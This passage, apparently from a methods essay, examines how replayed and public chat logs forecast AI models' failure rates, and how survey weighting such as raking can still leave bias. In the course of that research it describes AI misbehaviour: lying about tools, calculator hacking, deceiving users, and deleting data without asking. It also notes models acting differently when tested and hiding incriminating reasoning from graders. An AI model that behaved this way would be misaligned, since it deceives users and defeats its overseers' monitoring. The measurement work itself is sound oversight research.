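The researchers registered their forecasts publicly, so readers can see how the results changed. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but the team did not look at its failure rates until the next day. The forecasts in the tables above come from this second version.

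After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both of which had favoured replay. A programming error had worsened the forecasts from the challenging prompts, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the p-value for each comparison at each stage.

| Version | Replay against GPT-5.2's rates | Replay against challenging prompts |
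|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The advantage over the challenging prompts looked strong in April but is now marginal. The final p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the paper says the result should not be called confirmatory because the team corrected the comparison after seeing the data. The forecasts made before the release did not significantly outperform either alternative.

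OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered but doesn't mention that the published ones date from after the release. The published forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, since the team could not have fitted them to outcomes it had not seen. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI could have given the same warning in time to delay the model. The researchers deserve credit for publishing corrections that weakened their own case.

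### Separating a faulty replay from changed conversations

A forecast can miss because people started using the model differently, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions of real use. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic makes it possible to tell these apart. The total error is the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

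The first ratio on the right compares rates on different conversations, with the same model replying in the same test environment. The second compares rates in different environments, a replay and real use, with the same model and traffic. The equation resembles Kitagawa's split between mix and behaviour, but it multiplies the two parts instead of adding them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure occurs 40 times per 100,000 turns in real use. Replaying the new model on its own traffic gives a rate of 10, and replaying it on the old traffic gives 15. The faulty environment lowers the forecast by a factor of 4 and the old conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of about 2.7. Using newer conversations without fixing the environment would move the forecast toward 10, making it less accurate.

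For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changed conversations alone cannot explain even the threefold error on emotional reliance. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this difference.

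Reweighting would not have helped with these errors, because it changes how much each kind of conversation counts and cannot correct a failure rate that the test measured wrongly within every kind. A developer who saw a large forecast error and assumed that the mix of conversations had shifted would have worked on the smaller problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on a later version of the pipeline. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving users. To see which errors chance could explain, OpenAI used a funnel plot, as hospital statisticians do. If a failure occurs k₁ times in real use and k₂ times in the replay, chance alone would keep the ratio of the two rates within these limits about 90% of the time:

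e^(±1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

With 20 failures in each sample, the limits are a factor of 1.7 in either direction, and with 200 they are a factor of 1.2. The errors for disallowed content mostly fell within these limits, but several errors for misaligned behaviour fell outside them, so the environment still had faults.

OpenAI now compares the new model's replay with a replay of the old model on the same conversations, instead of with the old model's real rate, so a fault that affects both replays equally cancels out. With this method, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If the models did not differ, about two in 20 such tests would still look significant.

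After OpenAI changed its pipeline, it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it was no longer measuring the real rates in the same way. A company that keeps improving how it measures failure rates can end up testing few of its forecasts.

### Failure rates that move between releases and within them

Failure rates can change even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical type of failure, weekly rates within a release varied more than the average rate changed from one release to the next. For the quarter of types with the most variation, the change between releases was larger.

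Some of the weekly movement may be chance, because a week has fewer conversations than a whole release. OpenAI also adjusts the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, without announcing a new model. The researchers say these updates confound the comparison. They left GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because they had only two weeks of usage data for it.

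The finding makes any single "rate for GPT-5.2" hard to interpret. A before-and-after comparison of two models also includes the effects of changes in season, news events and perhaps system prompts. If students return from a holiday in the same week that a new model is released, the model will appear to have changed the rate of failures in schoolwork. Replaying the same conversations with both models removes that problem.

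It also affects which conversations to replay. The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecasts came from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, while the observed rates came from 12 to 26 March. A long window covers more kinds of use, but the researchers now think the most recent traffic would probably have given better forecasts.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations as tests or real use, labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional test suites, the figure was at least 98.9%. Questions in exam format and requests for a file called solution.py revealed that these were tests. The real conversations mistaken for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

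Recognizing a test may not be enough to distort a model's results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. On this evidence, conventional tests can make a model look less safe than it is, partly because it has guessed wrongly what the test is about. Replayed conversations give it less reason to guess, because the people in them were not trying to test a model.

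### Only one reply is new

The replay regenerates only one reply. The old model wrote every earlier reply, and the user was reacting to those replies. If the new model is more flattering, people may confide in it more, stay longer and become more dependent, but the replay holds all of that fixed. In the terms of the previous section, the course of the conversation is a mediator. Comparing two models on identical prefixes adjusts for it and so misses any harm the new model would cause by changing that course.

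Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. The decomposition is also somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4's own traffic contains conversations that GPT-5.4 had already shaped. Any effect of that shaping is included in the difference between the two sets of conversations, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. But that result concerns two similar models, and the graders judged only the final reply. They could miss a slow change over weeks of conversations with a companion if each reply looked acceptable by itself.

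### Tools that exist only in the simulation

Replay is harder when a model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers tested the approach on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge model received the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

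Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This is better evidence that the simulation can reproduce failure rates than its success at fooling a judge, especially as the team had tuned the simulator's instructions against that judge. In the GPT-5.6 forecast, the simulation predicted that Sol would more often do things that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and monitoring inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. The simulated version fooled the judge 42% of the time in that round.

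According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a later simulation of that model on internal coding tasks does not directly measure the safety of outside use. Those tasks reflect the habits of one company's staff.

### The same grader before and after

Both the forecast and the observed rate depend on an AI grader, which in this study was GPT-5 Thinking. Using the same grader for both makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all failures in both the replay and real use, the forecast can match the observed rate while both are half the true rate. The GPT-5.6 system card notes that the grader for factual errors raises many false alarms.

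For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning, which may include an acknowledgement that a claim is false. A new model whose reasoning included less of this evidence would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better, and the check after release would not expose the problem. In the Codex simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra did better on several tests of its behaviour, so much of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone cannot show how much.

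Outsiders cannot see the private reasoning or the logs, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public collection of conversations as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They also warn that an OpenAI grader may be "marking its own homework" when it compares OpenAI's models with those of other companies.

### Uses that have no past

Replay can only cover what people already do, so the support condition applies here too. If a new model can control a user's browser and the old one could not, the old traffic contains no conversations in which the new model might misuse that ability. The forecasts for the GPT-5 series worked as well as they did partly because each model replaced a similar one in the same product. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the forecasts are robust to a step change in what a model can do.

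Such changes are common. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Old chat logs contain little about how people will use such agents. Replay also misses more gradual changes in conversations, as users learn what a better model can handle and bring it harder problems. Nor does it catch failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI says are too rare to appear in the sample.

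A developer can still write tests for a new feature, but it has to guess how often people will encounter each situation, as with any other test suite. Releasing the feature to a few users first would supply real conversations to replay. Those users would probably differ from the general public, so the developer would still need to weight their conversations.

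## Predicting ChatGPT's failure rates from a public chat dataset

Outside researchers cannot sample ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat is a public dataset of about a million conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. In June 2026, OpenAI published a test of WildChat as a substitute for private traffic. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates estimated from WildChat differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations.

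OpenAI drew the WildChat conversations at random and did not weight them to resemble current use. An outsider could try to weight them with *raking*, which adjusts weights repeatedly until a sample matches published totals for several characteristics. Raking works well only if those characteristics already occur together in the sample about as often as they do in current use.

### Who used WildChat

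Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

These visitors were not typical ChatGPT users. Zhao and colleagues think most worked in or around IT, and some came from Reddit forums where people had shared the link. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would not make while logged in. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of users' turns in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public dataset. Just 211 WildChat users sent the same *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions)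 a total of 3,903 times to obtain explicit stories, or about 148 times per 100,000 turns. By comparison, GPT-5.4 produces disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 turns in real use.

A classifier labelled 61.9% of a sample of English conversations as writing help and only 6.7% as coding, even though the site's visitors were probably technical. Among the writing conversations, *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster in which people wrote prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In OpenAI's sample, about 67% of conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

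Repeat users make the dataset less informative than its size suggests. In the most extreme case in *RAW* (2026), a set of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 76% came from repeat users, and accounting for this made the standard error 6.55 times as large. With that increase, 100,000 conversations would be about as informative as 2,300 independent ones.

A random sample of WildChat can represent different populations, depending on what researchers remove first. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) also analysed 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, but excluded non-English, explicit and adversarial ones before sampling. A failure rate from that sample would not be comparable with OpenAI's.

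### OpenAI's test

As in its own forecasts, OpenAI replayed the conversations with a newer model writing the last reply. It published two sets of results, which cover different models and slightly different lists of failures. A factor of 2 in the table means the estimate was either twice or half the real rate.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
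| Conversations per model | 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Types of failure | 20 | 19 |
| Size of errors | Average factor of 2.44 | 95% within a factor of 11 |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |
| Misaligned behaviour: average error when the grader saw the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, without the reasoning | 3.1 | 4.0 |

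These errors are smaller than one might expect, given that the conversations were two to three years old and came from unusual users. The replay even reproduced calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the users had been talking to models that lacked this fault. The last two rows are also encouraging for outsiders, who cannot see a model's private reasoning, because the difference between them in the first column was not statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty, however, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled when the grader could not see the reasoning.

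The estimates are still rough. If an estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 turns could be wrong by a factor of 11, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Picking the better of two models 63.9% of the time is modestly better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

The previous model's failure rates may predict the next model's better than WildChat does. Using GPT-5.2's published rates to predict GPT-5.4's gives an average error of 1.8 or 2.0, depending on the type of average. WildChat's average error is 2.44, but that covers three models, so the comparison is inexact. It still suggests that WildChat is most useful when nobody has published earlier rates, as with most models from other companies. OpenAI could check the method only on its own models, and Williams and colleagues say it may work less well for others because WildChat's conversations were with OpenAI's models.

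### Failures that involve tools

Sheahan and Carroll classed six of their 19 types of failure as closest to *agentic* use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. These six include lying about tools, calculator hacking and falsely promising to work in the background. Their average error was about 37 times as large as that of the other 13. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors must account for most of that difference.

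They attribute the problem to WildChat's lack of agentic conversations. The replay environment may also be partly responsible, because it caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 even when OpenAI used its own recent traffic. The published WildChat results do not separate the two causes, and weighting would not fix either.

Newer public data would help only if they came from ordinary use. WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of WildChat, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the dataset. Much of this activity did not look like people chatting, so the study used only conversations from before September 2024.

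### Ranking models from four companies

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from OpenAI and three other companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of failures. Because every model answered the same prompts, this was direct standardization with WildChat as the standard mix. A different mix of prompts could change the models' ranking.

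The 11 models scored with both WildChat and Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, ranked in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). The WildChat scores might therefore reflect a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about rare dangers. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also had to use release dates to infer some of the model names in the published Petri chart.

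When the researchers repeated the test with o3 as the judge, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could equally favour the company's models, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

The ranking also uses responses from the models' APIs, so it does not reflect the effects of the system prompts and filters in each company's consumer app. Nobody has compared the ranking with the other companies' real failure rates, which those companies have not shared.

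### How raking works

If researchers knew how common each kind of conversation is today, they could use *importance weighting*, which weights each WildChat conversation by its kind's share of conversations today divided by that kind's share of WildChat. But companies tend to publish separate figures, such as the share of conversations that are technical and the share that are long, without saying how many are both.

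Raking needs only the separate totals. Fienberg (1970), in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits the procedure to W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan, who proposed it in 1940, and gives a simple proof that it converges. Devaud and Tillé (2019), in *Deville and Särndal's calibration*, trace the same adjustment back to Udny Yule in 1912. With two totals, it works like this:

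1. Give every prompt a weight of 1.
2. Multiply the weights of all technical prompts by one number, and those of all other prompts by another, so that the technical share is right.
3. Do the same for long and short prompts. This makes the technical share slightly wrong again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both shares are right.

In the invented example below, a researcher has 1,000 old prompts, of which 30% are technical and 15% are long. According to published totals, 15% of current prompts are technical and 40% are long.

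| Prompts | Number | Share of sample | After first matching technical share | After first matching long share | Final share | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, long | 50 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 1.31 |
| Technical, short | 250 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Other, long | 100 | 10.0% | 12.1% | 33.2% | 33.4% | 3.34 |
| Other, short | 600 | 60.0% | 72.9% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 0.86 |

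After one round, the technical share is 15.6%, slightly too high. A second round corrects it.

### What separate totals leave out

Suppose a model fails on 500 of every 100,000 long technical prompts and 20 of every 100,000 others. The unweighted sample gives an overall failure rate of 44 per 100,000, and raking raises it to 51.5. But if 12% of current prompts are both technical and long, the true rate is 77.6. Raking has closed less than a quarter of the gap, even though it exactly matches the totals for technical prompts and for long prompts.

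The error comes from assuming that the relationship between prompt length and topic has not changed. In the old sample, the odds that a technical prompt is long are 1.2 times the odds for other prompts, and raking keeps that ratio. If 12% of current prompts are both long and technical, the ratio is now about 8, perhaps because people have started giving models whole programming projects. The published totals would not show this change, because they are compatible with any share of long technical prompts from 0% to 15%, and so with any failure rate from 20 to 92.

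Raking can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. If only 3% of current prompts were long and technical, the true rate would be 34.4, and the unweighted estimate of 44 would be closer to it than the raked one.

If being technical and being long each added a fixed amount to the failure rate, the two totals would be enough to calculate the overall rate. *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* (Deville and Särndal, 1990) shows that missing combinations matter when the characteristics *interact*, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Length and technical content interact strongly in the example, since only the combination is risky. Such an interaction seems plausible for agentic failures, which may need both a technical task and many steps.

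Two recent studies of synthetic data show that raking to separate totals can leave combinations of characteristics largely unchanged. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) raked a set of AI-generated people to three separate totals. The totals then matched almost perfectly, but the distance from the official distribution of combinations fell only from 0.0056 to 0.0054. The remaining distance was no larger than chance would produce. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the simulated people's characteristics had been assigned independently of one another and raking could not supply the missing combinations.

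A company could solve the problem in the example by publishing one more number, the share of prompts that are both technical and long. The researcher could then weight all four groups directly.

### Other ways to match the same totals

Deville and Särndal treat raking as one case of *calibration*, which changes the original weights as little as possible while making the sample match the known totals:

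Minimize Σ G(wₖ, dₖ), subject to Σ wₖxₖ = t

Here dₖ is the original weight of conversation k and wₖ is its new weight. The list xₖ records its characteristics, such as 1 for technical and 0 for other, and t is the list of known totals. The function G measures how far a new weight is from the old one. Devaud and Tillé give the two most common choices:

| Method | Distance G(w, d) | New weight |
|---|---|---|
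| Linear | (w − d)² ÷ 2d | w = d × (1 + λ·x) |
| Raking | w × log(w/d) − w + d | w = d × e^(λ·x) |

The list λ has one number for each total, and solving the equations gives the numbers that make the totals match. In raking, adding two numbers in the exponent is the same as multiplying two factors, so the step-by-step procedure reaches this solution. Deming and Stephan apparently thought their procedure solved the linear version, a mistake Deming corrected in 1943.

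Linear weights can be negative, which makes little sense for a conversation. Raking weights are always positive but can become so large that a few conversations dominate the estimate. Some later versions set a minimum and a maximum weight.

The choice between the linear method and raking can matter a lot for WildChat. In the invented example, the linear method gives a 10.8% share of long technical prompts and a failure rate of 71.8, while raking gives 6.6% and 51.5. Both methods match the published totals exactly. The linear estimate is closer to the truth only because the example sets the true share at 12%, and raking would be right if the true share were 6.6%.

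Deville and Särndal proved that different distances give nearly the same answer in large samples. But their proof assumes a sample drawn at random, with known probabilities, from the target population, so that its totals are wrong only by chance. WildChat's users selected themselves, years earlier, on a different website. *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins* (Little and Wu, 1991) compares raking with three other methods when the sample comes from a population other than the target. A researcher weighting WildChat could run several methods and report the range of results. A wide range would be a sign that the result depends heavily on unknown combinations, although a narrow range would not prove the result correct.

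### Choosing what to weight on

The choice of characteristics to weight on can matter much more than the choice of weighting method. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested this for the American pollster Pew Research Center. It compared answers from more than 30,000 interviews with online survey volunteers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys.

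Without weights, the answers differed from the benchmarks by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Adding political characteristics, such as party and voter registration, to basic demographics reduced the average error by 1.4 points. More complicated statistical methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The best combination removed only about 30% of the original error.

Larger samples did not reduce the average error either. With raking on both sets of characteristics, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3. Replaying all of WildChat instead of 100,000 conversations would likewise make the estimate more precise, but it could still be biased.

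The weighting method probably mattered less for Pew than in the invented example because the samples needed less adjustment. The survey companies had already recruited people to match set demographic shares, whereas in the example the share of long prompts has to rise from 15% to 40%.

The political characteristics helped most with questions about political engagement, where they cut the error by 11.7 points, but they slightly increased the error on questions about personal finance. The characteristics that improve estimates of failure rates may also depend on the failure. Weighting WildChat by the share of coding might improve an estimate of how often a model lies about tools, but help little in estimating how often it encourages emotional reliance. A characteristic is useful for weighting if it affects the failure in question and has become more or less common since 2023. Country and language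 are convenient because WildChat records them, but for many failures they may help less than more relevant characteristics, as Pew's basic demographics did.

### Matching the categories in usage reports

Published usage reports could supply the totals. In 2025, OpenAI released a study of ChatGPT use, and Anthropic last updated its Economic Index in June 2026. The index shows how people use Claude by US state and occupation, and whether they work with Claude or delegate tasks to it. WildChat has each user's country and state but not their occupation, so a researcher would have to infer it from the conversation, preferably with the usage report's definitions and classifier.

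Coding shows how much these definitions matter. The classifier for WildChat labelled 6.7% of conversations as coding, while about 40% of conversations in the earlier study of Claude involved software development. If both figures measured the same thing, matching WildChat to Claude's traffic would mean multiplying the weight of each coding conversation by about 6 and of every other conversation by 0.64. But the WildChat classifier gave each conversation one label based on its first turn, whereas a conversation in the Claude study could count under several subjects. If someone asks for help with a report and later wants a program to draw its charts, the conversation might count only as writing in WildChat but as both writing and coding in the Claude study. Part of the sixfold weight would then correct for a difference in labelling rather than a difference in use.

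OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged self-harm in 0.05% of WildChat turns, and OpenAI's estimate for suicidal thoughts in ChatGPT messages is also 0.05%. The two figures came from different classifiers, so the match may not mean that the underlying rates are the same.

The totals must also describe the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed AI users and weighted them to match estimates of the AI-user population, built from published adoption figures and census data. Weighting to the whole adult population would have made the sample look more like people who do not use AI. For failures per 100,000 turns, the totals should be shares of turns rather than users. Totals from a report on one company's product may not fit another company's product.

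Even with matching categories and full information about combinations, the prediction would be reliable only if a technical prompt from 2023 carried about the same risk of failure as one from 2026. That is doubtful if people now ask for harder things.

No published study appears to have raked WildChat to current usage totals and checked the result against real failure rates. OpenAI could do this with little extra work, since it already has the graded replies and the real rates. The gain would probably be limited, because recent private conversations have close to the right mix and still give an average error of 1.75. Even very good weights would be unlikely to bring WildChat's error of 2.44 much below that. Outsiders could run a rougher version with GPT-5.4, whose failure rates are public, but they would need their own grader and could not see the model's reasoning.

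## A very large survey that was weighted and wrong: US vaccination in 2021

WildChat was old and came from an unusual website, but weighting can also fail on a very large, current sample from the right country. In 2021 the Delphi Group, a research team at Carnegie Mellon University, used Facebook to survey about 250,000 American adults a week about Covid-19. Although it weighted the answers by age, gender and state, its mid-May estimate of the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose was 17 percentage points too high.

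Researchers could detect the error because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, keeps an official count of vaccinations. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with that count.

| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
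| Answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 per wave | 1,000 per wave |
| Recruitment | Facebook news feed | Text message and email | Panel recruited by post |
| Weighted on | Age, gender, state, other unnamed attributes | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, urban or rural area, income, and party in 6 of 11 waves |
| Overestimate in mid-May, in points | 17 | 14 | 4.2 |
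| Range if the official count is off by 5% | 14–20 | 11–17 | 1–7 |

For Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The real error was roughly 70 times as large. The 95% intervals of Axios-Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Small surveys are not always this accurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, and most of the 29 were too high.

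### What the weights left out

Delphi-Facebook did not weight on education or race. In late March, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults. They were also the least vaccinated education group in the Household Pulse survey, where 39% of them were vaccinated, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees.

Direct standardization shows roughly how much this mattered. Applying the Household Pulse vaccination rates to Delphi-Facebook's education mix gives 49.6%, and applying them to the real mix gives 46.5%. Weighting on education would have removed about 3 of the 11 points by which Delphi-Facebook was too high at the time. Weighting on race would have helped too, but Household Pulse weighted on both and was still 14 points too high in May. Neither survey asked about party support or adjusted for rural residence, both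 of which are linked to vaccination.

Bradley and colleagues also reweighted the Axios-Ipsos answers from late March using only age and gender. This made the estimate one point worse but still only 2 points too high, so most of the difference between the two surveys must have come from something other than the weights. The most likely cause is recruitment. Ipsos recruits its panel from a list of postal addresses and gives tablets and internet access to people who have none.

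The wording of the question may have contributed. Delphi-Facebook asked people whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply from the team behind the Delphi-Facebook survey, suggests as one of many possible explanations that unvaccinated people might have found the Axios-Ipsos question easier to answer honestly.

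### Meng's identity

The analysis uses a formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. It splits the error of a survey, meaning the sample average minus the population average, into three factors:

Error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey (1 for people who answered, 0 for everyone else) and the outcome (1 for vaccinated people, 0 for others).
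- √((N − n) ÷ n) measures how much of the population is missing, where N is the number of people in the population and n the number who answered. It is zero if everybody answers.
- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If a share p of people are vaccinated, it equals √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5. If everyone had the same vaccination status, σ would be zero and any sample would give the right answer.

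If f is n ÷ N, the share of people who answer, then the error equals the covariance between answering and the outcome, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. Because this is algebra, the formula holds for any sample, however the researchers collected it, provided that people answer truthfully. If some do not, a ρ calculated from the total error also includes the effect of their false answers.

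Suppose that 250,000 of 250 million adults answer, half of all adults are vaccinated, and ρ is 0.01. The middle factor is √999, or 31.6, so the error is 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.158, or 15.8 percentage points. A simple random sample of ten people has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √10, also 15.8 points, so the 250,000 answers are about as accurate as a random sample of ten. Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi-Facebook's *effective sample size* in April 2021 was below ten. Their measure includes bias, while the more common one reflects only the precision lost to unequal weights.

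In this example, a correlation of 0.01 means that vaccinated people were nearly twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people (0.132% versus 0.068%). The correlation is tiny because hardly anyone in either group answered. In a random sample from the same population, it would typically be even smaller, around 0.00006.

If the survey had collected only 2,500 answers with the same twofold difference, it would also have been wrong by 15.8 points. Its margin of error would have been about 2 points, compared with 0.2 points for the large survey. As in Pew's tests of online volunteers, extra answers add precision without reducing the bias, so they make people more confident in a wrong estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

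Researchers can't calculate ρ from the survey alone, because it has no data on people who didn't answer, so they have to work backwards from an error they already know. Meng did this with a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election and found a ρ of about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400.

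### Selection inside the weighting groups

Weighting on age and gender corrects for young men answering less often than older women, but not for vaccinated people answering more often than unvaccinated people of the same age and gender.

Suppose a state has a million women aged 25 to 44, half of them vaccinated. If 2% of the vaccinated women and 1% of the unvaccinated women answer a survey, it gets 10,000 answers from vaccinated women and 5,000 from unvaccinated women, and estimates a vaccination rate of 67% instead of 50%. Weighting by age group, gender and state doesn't change the estimate for this group, because all 15,000 women get the same weight.

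Raking to more totals would help only if the added characteristics explained why vaccinated women answered more often. If education fully explained the difference, weighting on education would remove the bias. If trust in government explained it, the researchers would need to know each respondent's level of trust and how trust was distributed in the population. Weighting is guaranteed to remove the bias only if vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same weighting group are equally likely to answer.

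Weighting can fail to correct even the characteristics it uses. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, studied the Indian version of the Facebook survey. It overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and its median effective sample size was 2. After weighting by age and gender, the sample was still 66% male, while the Indian adult population was 52% male. One likely reason is that Facebook took gender from profiles, and many Indians share accounts or misstate their gender online.

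### Whether the survey was still good for comparisons

Reinhart and Tibshirani agree that their survey overestimated vaccination. They argue that they designed it to detect changes and local outbreaks, which requires many responses every day but can still be done if the bias is steady. Bradley and colleagues object that the team also published estimates of the vaccination rate. They add that the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the increase in vaccination.

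Reinhart and Tibshirani use an invented population to show that the error can grow even if the selection stays the same. Half the people are twice as likely as the rest to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey. The survey's estimate is then always 1.2 times the true rate. It gives 12% when the truth is 10%, and 72% when the truth is 60%, so the error grows from 2 points to 12. With this kind of selection, proportional changes are still measured correctly, here a sixfold rise, but the rise in percentage points is overstated by a fifth.

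Ranking the states is a better test of the defence. The survey's ranking agreed with the CDC's on only about 66% of pairs of states in March, but on 89% by May (Kendall rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.78). March was a hard test because the states' vaccination rates were still close together. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculate that to rank the states as accurately as their survey did, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, far fewer than 250,000 but far more than ten.

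The team also points out that its estimates rose with the official figures in every state. This is weaker evidence, because the share of people who have had a first dose can only go up, so almost any survey would have shown an increase.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence independently and found that the survey's effective sample size was larger for changes over time and for differences between men and women than for the overall vaccination rate. The defence therefore holds reasonably well for comparisons where similar selection affects both sides, but it does not help a health official who needs to know how close a state is to herd immunity.

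### Chat logs from users who allow their use

An AI system's failure rate per 100,000 turns is a level, like the vaccination rate, so it can have the same kind of error. OpenAI's replay study used a random sample, but drew it from a pool that excluded some traffic, including temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and users who had not shared their data.

Meng's identity gives the error from using the pool to represent all traffic. If f is the share of all turns that are in the pool:

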